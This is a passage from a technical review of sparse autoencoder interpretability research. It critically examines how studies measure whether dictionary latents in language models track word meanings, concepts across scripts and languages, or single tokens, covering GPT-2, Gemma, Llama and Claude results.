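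*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built from words of this kind. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair share a word that is a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" has the same meaning in "The space between his teeth" and "They stopped at an open space in the jungle", but a different meaning in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether".

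They put each sentence and its word into a fixed template, ran the model, and noted which latent had the highest activation at the word. A good dictionary should have the same top latent when the meaning is the same and different top latents when it is not. Each pair falls into one of four groups:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
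| Different top latents | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Two scores follow from the counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which the top latent stays the same. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which it changes.

The "space" pair shows how the test should work. In the logit lens, the top latent for outer space promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top latent for the gap between teeth promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

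Minegishi and colleagues trained dictionaries on all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and found that specificity rises from about layer 6. In layer 4, specificity was markedly higher for the attention output dictionary than for the residual stream and MLP output dictionaries. They conclude that the model separates meanings gradually with depth and that attention contributes to this. This conclusion is plausible because only attention can bring in the earlier words that show which meaning applies.

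Specificity is a poor measure on its own. If the top latent were chosen at random from a dictionary of 24,576, the same one would almost never come up twice, and specificity would be nearly 1. Minegishi and colleagues report this problem and recommend accuracy or the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Precision here is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the meaning is also the same. The random dictionary has an accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing, and an F1 score near zero.

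This casts doubt on both findings. In the deeper layers, the dictionaries also reconstruct the activations less accurately and have more active latents, so the top latent may change more often for reasons unrelated to meaning. The attention dictionary has higher specificity but a lower F1 score than the other two, as one would expect if its top latent changed easily whether or not the meaning did.

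*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) gives another reason for caution about attention. It compares a model's activations in two cases: when the same word has two different meanings, and when two different words have the same meaning. In the attention outputs of every model and layer tested, activations were more similar when the word was the same than when the meaning was the same. So attention brings in context, but its output still carries a good deal of information about the word itself.

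Recall and specificity are more informative together. They show how often the top latent stays the same for each type of pair, here for three public dictionaries that Minegishi and colleagues tested:

| Model | Same top latent, same meaning | Same top latent, different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

The GPT-2 dictionary separates some of the meanings. For the other two models, a change of meaning makes almost no difference to the top latent, and with 556 pairs of each type, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

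The test uses only the top latent in each sentence, so dictionaries that fail it may still have latents for separate meanings. Suppose a dictionary has one latent that activates strongly on "space" in every context and two that activate more weakly, one for each meaning. The general latent comes first in both sentences, so the pair counts as a failure even though the weaker latents distinguish the meanings.

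The test can also give false positives. In one pair, "ball" means a dance in one sentence and an object in a game in the other. In the sentence about the dance, the tokens that the top latent promotes most are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". Minegishi and colleagues take "park", the fifth token on the list, as a sign of the social event, but it more likely completes "ballpark". The two sentences have different top latents, but the one for the dance sentence seems to respond to "ball" as the beginning of a longer word.

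### Counting all the active latents

Ait Hou and Hwa avoid the problem of looking only at the top latent by examining every latent that is active on a word. They used 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings, and about ten sentences for each meaning. A latent counts as active for a word if it fires in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one meaning. It counts as sense-blind if it fires for both meanings and its average activations for them differ by less than half a standard deviation.

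By this measure, 18–32% of the active latents in a GPT-2 dictionary of about 32,000 are sense-blind, depending on the layer. The range is nearly the same (22–33%) in a dictionary four times as wide, so adding latents did not improve separation. Minegishi and colleagues found a small benefit from width in layer 4, where accuracy rose from 0.60 with 6,144 latents to 0.67 with 49,152 and then levelled off.

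The remaining latents, a large majority, are not necessarily latents for particular meanings of a word. With only ten sentences per meaning, roughly a quarter of latents with no real difference in response between the two meanings would exceed the half-standard-deviation limit through random variation alone. A latent for finance in general would also respond differently to the two meanings of "bank", even though it is not a latent for that word.

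A sense-blind latent also isn't always a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, latent 5132 at layer 8, is sense-blind for 232 different words, among them "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes lexical form, but a latent that responds alike to so many unrelated words can't identify any of them, and it may track something common to nouns and verbs in general. The share of sense-blind latents therefore doesn't measure how many latents detect words.

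### Separate latents for "bank", "spring" and "cookies"

Several dictionaries from 2026 appear to have separate latents for different meanings of the same word. Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, built a search engine that describes documents by latents instead of words. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on DistilBERT, a small language model that reads text in both directions, and then adjusted both the model and the dictionary for search. To see how the latents relate to words, they compared the latents with the words that SPLADE, an existing search method, assigns to the same 10,000 documents.

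For each word and latent, they computed the share of the latent's documents that contain the word and the share of the word's documents in which the latent is active. These are top-token share and coverage, measured over documents instead of positions. If the first share is at least 60% and the second is at most 40%, they treat the word as ambiguous and the latent as covering one of its meanings.

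For example, four latents for "bank" respond in documents about financial banks, and a fifth responds to mentions of an actress named Banks and of the Outer Banks, a chain of islands. For "spring", one latent responds to mentions of the season, and another responds to mentions of the town of Bonita Springs and of box springs for mattresses.

A simpler explanation for these examples is that the latents detect the tokens "springs" and "banks". The passages for the latent that responds to both a town in Florida and a part of a bed all contain "springs", while those for the season contain "spring". Similarly, the passages about finance contain "Bank" or "bank's", and the others contain "Banks". Zong and colleagues also counted documents, so their figures don't show which word in a document made the latent fire.

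*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives examples that are harder to explain by spelling. Levinson trained two dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2 Large, one ordinary and one with a penalty on latents whose directions are easy to build from a small set of shared directions. The ordinary dictionary has one latent for "too" and one for "let". The penalized dictionary has separate latents for "too" as excess ("it was too hot") and "too" as addition ("me too"), and three for "let", used for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary dictionary has a single latent for "cookies", while the penalized one has one for baking and two for web browsers.

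So an ordinary dictionary can merge uses of a word even when the model's activations contain enough information to separate them. If the dictionary has no latent for one meaning, that is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

However, the separation is less clean than the descriptions of these latents suggest. Levinson reports the correlation $\varphi$ between the firings of each ordinary latent and those of its replacements. If $S$ is the set of positions where the ordinary latent fires and $A$ the set for one replacement, then for latents that fire rarely

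$$\varphi \approx \frac{|A \cap S|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|S|}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \varphi^2 \le \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The square of the correlation is thus a lower limit on the share of the ordinary latent's firings that the replacement covers. For "cookies", the correlations are 0.741 for the baking latent and 0.875 for one of the web latents, so they cover at least 55% and 77% of the original firings. These shares add up to more than 100%, which means both latents fire on at least 31% of the original firings. The same calculation gives an overlap of at least 14% for the two "too" latents. For the three "let" latents, the squares add up to 0.90, so those latents may not overlap at all.

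## Latents that follow a meaning across different wordings

A contextual concept latent fires on a particular meaning, whichever words express it, and doesn't fire when those words mean something else. A latent that fires on "cookies" only in recipes isn't a contextual concept latent, because it still depends on the word "cookies".

Take a latent with the label "doctors". Five changes to a text can test that label, and each one exposes a kind of latent that would pass the tests in the rows above it:

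| Change to the text | The latent should | What the change exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "physician" for "doctor" | keep firing | a latent for the word "doctor" |
| Paraphrase: "the woman who set his broken arm" | keep firing | a latent for a short list such as "doctor", "physician" and "surgeon" |
| Translation into Spanish | keep firing | a latent for a long list of English medical words and phrases |
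| Another script | keep firing | a latent for medical words in any language that uses the Latin alphabet |
| Same word, other meaning: "to doctor the accounts" | go silent | a latent for medical words in every language and script |

Without the last row, a latent could pass by firing on all text. Testing on unrelated text would rule out that latent, but not one that fires on a list of words in several languages, since it wouldn't fire on unrelated text either. Ruling out that kind of latent requires text that uses the same words with another meaning, as with "space" and "bank" in the previous section. Paraphrase is also a demanding test. Some latents labeled "reasoning" stop firing when the text is paraphrased, and a section below covers them.

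Real latents pass these tests only partly, so researchers report how often they pass. Researchers also have to choose where in the text to measure a latent's activation, because a paraphrase may have no position that corresponds to "doctor". Most of the studies below use either the last token or an average over all tokens, and the choice affects what they can find.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

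The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer. In the largest, which has about 34 million latents, the strongest activations of latent 31164353 are nearly all on references to the bridge. When the researchers forced this latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to write as if it were the bridge.

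Anthropic also tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. The latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every sentence. The Greek article spells out the English name in Greek letters, while the Russian one translates it, so neither shared spelling nor shared sound can explain both results. The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic trained the dictionary only on text.

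A named entity is a hard case for the definition because a name has few synonyms. Those opening sentences all contain the bridge's name in some form, so they test translation and script but not paraphrase. A description such as "the red suspension bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay" would test paraphrase. A Russian text about the Golden Gate of Kyiv, a medieval gateway whose name consists of the same two words, could be used for the last row of the table.

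The latent also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges, so its meaning has no sharp boundary. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model uses weak activation for related ideas and that the dictionary separates concepts imperfectly. They call the Wikipedia test a basic check. They found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires on its concept, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias.

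Two latents from the smallest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity", which has about a million latents, give better evidence on when a concept latent should not fire. One fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" to add numbers, but not when the code defines it to multiply them. It also fires when "bar" only calls another function that adds. The other fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. "Errors in code" would therefore be a better label for it than "typos".

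Templeton and colleagues chose these latents as examples, so they show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The conversion keeps the words and their meaning but changes nearly every token, though not punctuation. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used this conversion to test whether latents depend on spelling.

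The test set has 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which of 65,536 latents were active on the last token, at three or four layers per model. If $F(s)$ is the set of active latents for sentence $s$, the overlap between two sentences is the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either:

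$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

| Serbian original compared with | All five models | 270M model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same sentence in the other script | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| a paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.51 |
| a paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| an unrelated sentence in the other script | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
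| an unrelated English sentence | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the latents less than paraphrasing does. This is true of the models with 4 billion parameters or more. In the smallest model, paraphrasing disturbs them less, and a sentence in the other script overlaps only slightly more with the original than an unrelated sentence does.

Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the result in the third row. A model may have read the same news story in both scripts and learned to link the two versions, but it probably hasn't read an original in one script alongside this particular paraphrase in the other.

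Measuring overlap at the last token leaves out most token latents. A latent for the word "river" fires on "river" but not on the full stop that normally ends the sentence. The result therefore describes only the latents that are active once the model has processed the whole sentence, and it can't be taken as typical of the dictionary. The full stop is the same token in both scripts, which could raise the overlap, but the unrelated sentences normally end with one too, so the baseline already accounts for this.

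### Script, language, wording and meaning in Gemma-3-27B

Karne then ran a larger study with better controls, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026). It uses 300 sentences from news, textbooks and travel guides, with professional translations, so that each exists in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each version is paired with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest, mostly by a few words.

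The first half of the study measures overlap at the last token in all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. If two sentences have the same number of active latents, a Jaccard index of $J$ means they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of them. The last column uses this formula.

| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean Jaccard | Share of latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
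| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Meaning as well | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The fourth row is the most important because its sentences share little except their meaning. Their overlap dips in the first layer or two, climbs to 0.57 in the lower middle of the model and then declines. In the other comparisons, overlap between the two scripts stays high until it drops sharply near the output, overlap between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half of the model, and overlap between English paraphrases is roughly flat.

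The order of the rows is the same in smaller Gemma models and with much wider dictionaries. In Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, the overlap is lower throughout (0.48 for a change of script), but the pattern across layers is similar. Cyrillic text takes more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, but differences in token count explain only about 3% of the variation in overlap between scripts.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to find the opposite in Gemma-2-2B. They identified the latents associated with particular languages twice, once from text in its native script and once from the same text in Latin letters, and the two sets had little overlap. But they compared only latents that distinguish languages, which are the ones most likely to depend on spelling, whereas Karne counted every active latent.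 Karne also points out that romanized text is rare for many languages, while Serbian is commonly written in Latin letters.

*RomanLens* (2025) swaps activations between native-script and romanized inputs, and the results suggest that models encode concepts similarly in both. If so, there are shared directions that a sparse autoencoder could learn, but the experiments don't show that any individual latent has learned one.

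### From overlapping sets to single latents

The main objection to the overlap studies is that two sets of active latents can overlap a good deal even if no single latent is invariant. Suppose 18 latents are active on each of two sentences and ten are the same, which gives a Jaccard index of 10/26, or 0.38. In one dictionary, ten latents might follow the meaning through every change of wording while the other eight depend on the form of the text. In another, each latent might stay active through only 56% of the changes, so that none follows the meaning reliably. Both dictionaries would have about the same average overlap.

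The shared latents might also represent something other than a sentence's content. Karne matched the unrelated partners for language and length but not for type of text, so a latent for news style would count as shared meaning. Karne acknowledges that the first Serbian study doesn't identify individual latents or test whether the shared ones affect the model's output.

The second half of the Gemma-3-27B study does follow individual latents. At layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, Karne took latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model discarded those that described spelling, formatting or a language instead of content. That left between 287 and 796 latents per layer. If such a latent really follows its concept, it should also fire on every other version of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of latent–sentence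 pairs in which it doesn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Unrelated Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 76.8% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 96.0% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 95.1% |

These figures considerably weaken the objection. If every latent had the same 56% chance of still firing after each change in wording, a latent that had fired on two versions would fail to fire on a third version about 44% of the time. The observed failure rates are all lower, and most are less than half that. Some latents are therefore much more dependable than others, as in the first of the two imagined dictionaries.

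The last column is a weak test of whether the latents stay silent when the meaning is absent. At layer 16, they fire on 23% of unrelated sentences, so some of them probably respond to something very general. By layer 40, they fire on about 4%. But unrelated sentences seldom contain the same words with another meaning, so even the later latents could be multilingual word detectors.

### Where the labels fail

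The same table shows that a latent can follow a concept in English and Russian but miss it in Serbian. At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The gap is wider in the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, where the miss rates at layer 22 are 54% for Serbian and 6% for English paraphrases.

Part of the Serbian gap comes from how Karne selected the latents. Karne chose ones that had already fired on English and Russian, which favours other versions in those languages, so Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper limit.

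The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem. The ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses rises from 1.02 at layer 16, effectively no difference, to 1.35 at layer 53. Serbian Cyrillic does worse even though it shares its alphabet and many words with Russian, which might have helped. At layer 40, a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. But another latent in that layer, for "diseases and conditions", misses a sentence about infectious diseases only when it is in Latin letters.

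Karne proposes that latents work best on the forms of text most common in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is probably in Latin letters. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study doesn't vary the training data to test it.

When a latent doesn't fire on a new wording, the model may still represent the concept. Karne notes that a more general latent may fire instead. JumpReLU also sets activations below a latent's threshold to zero, so a small drop can turn off a latent that was only just above it. At layer 31, about 12% of active latents are within 10% of their thresholds.

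Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest excerpts in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labeled concept in only 58%. In the other cases, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason. For example, a latent labeled "emergency preparedness" fires on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English but not in Serbian Cyrillic. We learn little about emergency preparedness from this miss, because the label already fit the English sentence poorly.

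When Karne left in the latents whose labels describe spelling or language, the miss rates hardly changed at layers 31 and 53. At layer 16 they were lower, at 14% for Serbian Latin instead of 21%. So among latents that fire in both English and Russian, a label that names content does not indicate greater invariance.

### Similar texts and paraphrases

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably single latents fire on similar English texts. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 excerpts on which the latent fires and had the model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. They excluded latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened, then tested 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

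Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, all but 82 fired on more than half of the new texts, though 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the latent's own excerpts, compared with 83% of excerpts on which it fired, so poor imitations don't explain the misses. Latents in wider dictionaries were also less sensitive on average.

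Low sensitivity is evidence against a latent's label, but a high score is not evidence that the latent is a concept latent. In Tian and colleagues' example, the original excerpts and the new ones all contain the word "watermelon", so a single-token latent would get a perfect score.

A paraphrase is a better test because it changes some of the words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, averaged the vectors of each text at layer 8 of GPT-2 and checked whether a latent active on the original was still active on a paraphrase. Common latents stayed active 99.8% of the time in a dictionary of 3,072 latents with 32 active, and 95.6% of the time in one of 12,288 with 128 active. Rare latents stayed active 65.0% of the time in the first dictionary and 58.5% in the second. On a larger set of new texts, the figure for rare latents in the second dictionary was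 46.7%.

The rate for common latents overstates their invariance. Huang and colleagues call a latent common if it is active at least half the time, so it would often be active on an unrelated text too. Rare latents are active less than 5% of the time, so their rate of 47–65% is far above chance and is better evidence of invariance, even though it is lower. Averaging over the text weakens both results, because a paraphrase that keeps a name or technical term may also keep its token latent active.

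Many of the failures come from TopK selection. Active latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. One rare latent ranked 128th on the original text, the last rank TopK kept, and fell to 155th on a paraphrase. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the failure rate for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three widths, while width made little difference. A test that records only whether a latent fires can therefore miss a direction that still responds to the meaning, but slightly too weakly to be selected.

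For more abstract concepts, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) tests single latents for five personality traits. The test uses 500 pairs of texts per trait, with one text in each pair expressing the trait and the other its opposite. A language model reworded all the texts without changing their meaning. The latent for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the 500 texts that express the trait and on 20 of the 500 that express its opposite. The latent for openness was much less selective, with 208 and 113 active texts respectively. Both latents passed the study's thresholds, but only the one for conscientiousness comes close to meeting the definition, and it was still inactive on about 30% of the texts that express the trait.

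### A part of speech

To test whether a latent represents nouns, we can replace "dog" with an unrelated noun such as "bicycle". A synonym would not work because it would preserve the meaning as well as the part of speech. It is easier to test whether the latent stays inactive on verbs, because many English words, such as "drink", can be either a noun or a verb.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for latents of this kind in Llama-3-8B. They used a dictionary of 131,072 latents for layer 30 and an English corpus of about 250,000 tokens in which linguists had marked 17 parts of speech. For each category, they trained a classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier. They then counted how many of the top-ranked latents were needed for 95% of the category's tokens to activate at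 least one of them.

Every category needed more than one latent. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed four, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60. Together, the groups contain 498 latents, and a classifier using only these was about as accurate as one using the whole dictionary.

Each category's group of latents also fires on tokens from other categories. Bondielli and colleagues measure distinctiveness by dividing the rate at which a category's group fires on that category's tokens by the sum of all 17 groups' rates on those tokens. A perfect score is 1, and groups that fired equally on everything would score 0.06. The average was 0.27, which means that three or four groups are active on a typical token. The noun and verb groups overlap on a word like "drink", even though latents for parts of speech should distinguish its noun and verb uses.

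Word detectors could explain much of this. As Bondielli and colleagues point out, a category with only a few fixed words needs no abstraction, because one latent per word will cover it. They argue that word identity plays a minor role overall, since a classifier trained on categories assigned to words at random reached an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the real categories. But this control shows only that the classifier doesn't memorize arbitrary lists. Nouns have similar embeddings, so even without context, a classifier can learn real categories from embeddings more easily than random ones. The study's baseline supports this reading, since a classifier given only the embeddings also reached 0.88.

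A latent can also seem to track grammar when it actually tracks position. In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", several latents fired on the pronoun "I". When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, these latents fired on the number instead, because they were responding to the first token.

### A class such as "fish"

A latent for fish should fire on "trout" and on a description of an animal with gills, although neither is a synonym of "fish". In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained dictionaries only on prompts that describe members of a class without naming the class, and then gave the model the class word. For the animal classes in Llama-3-8B, they compared the 32 latents that fired most strongly on the class word with the 32 that fired most often on the descriptions. The two lists shared 25 latents for reptiles, 23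 for fish, 22 for birds and 15 for mammals.

These latents can't have been learned as detectors of the word "fish", because the word wasn't in the dictionary's training data. They might still detect related words, such as "fins", whose vectors are similar to that of "fish". Some of the shared latents may also stand for animals in general or for the format of the prompts, in which case the lists for fish and birds would overlap too. The classification results suggest that the latents also carry information about the kind of animal, at least in Llama-3-8B. With the best attention head, they assigned 92% of the animal descriptions to the right one of six classes in that model, but only 27% in GPT-2 Small, where guessing would give 17%.

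The overlap counts again compare whole lists, so they don't identify a latent for fish. They also can't test whether a latent stays silent when a word has a different meaning, because a class word on its own has no context to settle its meaning. Saurez and colleagues found that when they mixed descriptions of fruits and companies, one vector for the bare word "Apple" worked about as well as separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple", with accuracies of 69% and 66%. They conclude that the bare word carries both meanings at once. A latent for fish would need to be tested on whole sentences, including some that use the word in another sense, such as "fishing for compliments".

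## How common each kind is from early to late layers

Researchers measure how much a dictionary's latents depend on particular tokens in four main ways, each of which captures a different property. This is the main reason published figures for single-token latents in GPT-2 Small range from 1.48% to 76%.

### Four measures of dependence on tokens

Token concentration is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its few most activating tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use the 30 tokens on which the latent's average activation is highest. A latent for the seven days of the week therefore gets the top score of 1, like a latent for one word. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut each text to 64 tokens. A latent that rarely fires in a sample can also score 1, because if it fires at only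 25 positions, it fires on at most 25 different tokens.

Token entropy uses all of a latent's tokens instead of the top few. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Suppose a latent has 60% of its activation on "doctor", 20% on "doctors", 10% on "physician" and 10% on "surgeon". Its entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 1.09 nats (natural-log units). Since $e^{1.09}$ is about 3, its activation is spread about as widely as that of a latent that responds equally to three tokens. A latent with all its activation on one token has an entropy of zero. Ma and colleagues report normalized entropy, which divides the entropy by its largest possible value. For four tokens that value is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so the normalized entropy here is 0.79.

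*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) computes entropy only from the excerpts that activate a latent most, which leaves out the latent's weaker activations.

Entropy does not separate token latents from concept latents. A grammatical latent that fires equally on 1,000 plural nouns has an entropy of 6.9 nats, even though the current token nearly always determines whether it fires. The invented latent for "the" in mathematics has 95% of its firings on "the". If the rest are spread equally over ten other words and all firings are equally strong, its entropy is only 0.31 nats, close to the 0.14 nats for the latent that fires on "the" everywhere. Yet it fires on fewer than 4% of the occurrences of "the", and context determines which ones. High entropy can also mean that a latent has no clear meaning.

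The third measure removes the context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which latents fired strongly. Of the four measures, this is the closest to the definition of a token-identity latent, because it tests whether the token alone is enough to make a latent fire. A latent for "the" in mathematics should not fire on a bare "the". But the test also counts some concept latents, because even one word can indicate a topic. A latent for mathematics as a topic, for example, may well fire on a bare "theorem".

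The fourth measure is the complexity of a structured description. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, had a language model describe latents in a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word and its inflected forms, and a "field" matches any word from a domain such as colours. A "context" limits a match to one kind of text. A description can put these parts in sequence or list them as alternatives. For example, a latent for "expected to" gets the lexeme "expect" followed by the symbol "to". The number and type of parts indicate how complex the latent is.

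### Two counts of GPT-2 Small

Cho and colleagues report that 364 latents in GPT-2 Small (1.48%) meet their three conditions, which require one complete word to dominate a latent's strongest activations. When they lower the required gap ratio to 0.2 and the required purity to 0.5, and also accept word fragments and punctuation, the count rises to 7,171 (29.2%).

Both percentages are counts from all 12 dictionaries divided by the width of one dictionary, 24,576. The counts are 0.12% and 2.4% of all 294,912 latents. The choice of thresholds still changes the result by a factor of 20.

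The count also depends on the data used. When Cho and colleagues exported the activation lists from Neuronpedia again and used the top ten activations instead of the top twenty, 164 latents met the strict conditions instead of 364. The shorter list should make little difference, because going from five activations to ten changed the count only from 219 to 164, so the two exports probably differ.

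The strict conditions select 331 latents in the first dictionary (1.35% of its latents), 17 in the second, and 16 in the other ten combined.

Dooms and Wilhelm get a very different result for dictionaries from the same series, which Bloom trained for GPT-2 Small. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

They give more detail for layer 8, where 76% of the latents fired on at least one token by itself. They used these results to predict which tokens would activate each latent. The prediction matched the top activation for 39% of the latents that had fired, and at least one activation for 66%. These are 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary, and the overall estimate falls between them.

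They also labelled the first 21 latents of that dictionary by hand. Nine respond to a single token, including "told", "example", "With" and "recipe" (or its plural). Four more each respond to a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Nine out of 21 is 43%, within the estimated 35–45%, although a sample this small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 63%.

Only one latent in the same layer of the same series meets Cho and colleagues' strict conditions. The two studies therefore get different results for the same latents, and the difference must come from what they count.

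Part of the difference is that Dooms and Wilhelm include fragments, punctuation and latents that several tokens share. They suggest that only the most common tokens have their own latent and less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. But this doesn't explain latents such as those for "told" and "example", which respond to one complete word.

The gap ratio is the more likely explanation for these cases, because it can reject a latent even if all its strongest activations are on one word. By layer 8, attention has added context to every vector, so a latent for "told" will respond a little differently to each occurrence of the word. Its top twenty activations are then likely to decrease smoothly, without a large gap at the top.

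The strict count therefore greatly underestimates how many layer 8 latents respond mainly to one word. The 76% figure is too high because it includes every latent that at least one word can trigger on its own. The hand labels and the 35–45% estimate are rough, but they are the best available figures for this dictionary.

The figure for pairs gives some idea of how many latents need context. If every latent that reconstructs a single token also counts for pairs, 25–35% of latents respond to a pair but not to a single token. These are the simplest token-in-context latents, because they need only one preceding token as context. About 30% of latents respond to neither a single token nor a pair.

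That remainder contains most of the candidates for contextual concept latents. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a minority of latents at layer 8 do not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and that these show more interesting semantic behaviour. However, a latent might also not respond to these sequences because it detects a rare word or a long fixed phrase.

### Wider dictionaries

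The share of single-token latents depends on the dictionary's width as well as the model. Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with 4 to 32 times as many latents as the model has dimensions. Under their strict conditions, the share rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, roughly in proportion to width to the power of 0.3. Doubling the width would then raise the share by 23% and multiply the number of single-token latents by about 2.5.

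Dooms and Wilhelm found a similar trend at layer 8, using dictionaries of different widths. The smallest dictionaries have no latents for individual tokens or small sets of tokens. Latents in the medium-sized ones each respond to several tokens, and latents in the largest respond to specific tokens. Feature splitting should produce this pattern when a latent for a group of words divides into latents for the separate words.

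Splitting can also lower the count of token latents. When a latent for "the" divides into latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, the narrower latents no longer fire on a bare "the", so the test on isolated tokens would not count them as token latents. Small dictionaries can also contain single-token latents, as Bricken and colleagues' " P" latent shows. But they trained their dictionaries on the MLP of a one-layer model, where the best way to divide a limited number of latents may differ from the best way in GPT-2's residual stream.

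Cho and colleagues' second detector, which compares decoder vectors with token embeddings, never selects more than 1% of a layer. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selects 0.96% of a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 1.00% of one with about 65,000. Both figures are close to the limit, so their similarity is not good evidence that width makes no difference. In a comparison of eight types of training at the same layer, most types gave 0.92–0.99%. The detector could not have shown a share above 1% for any type, so these results are weak support for Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the activation function has little effect on prevalence. The lower shares for two types, 0.38% and 0.42%, are more informative because they are well below the limit.

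### Model size and Llama Scope

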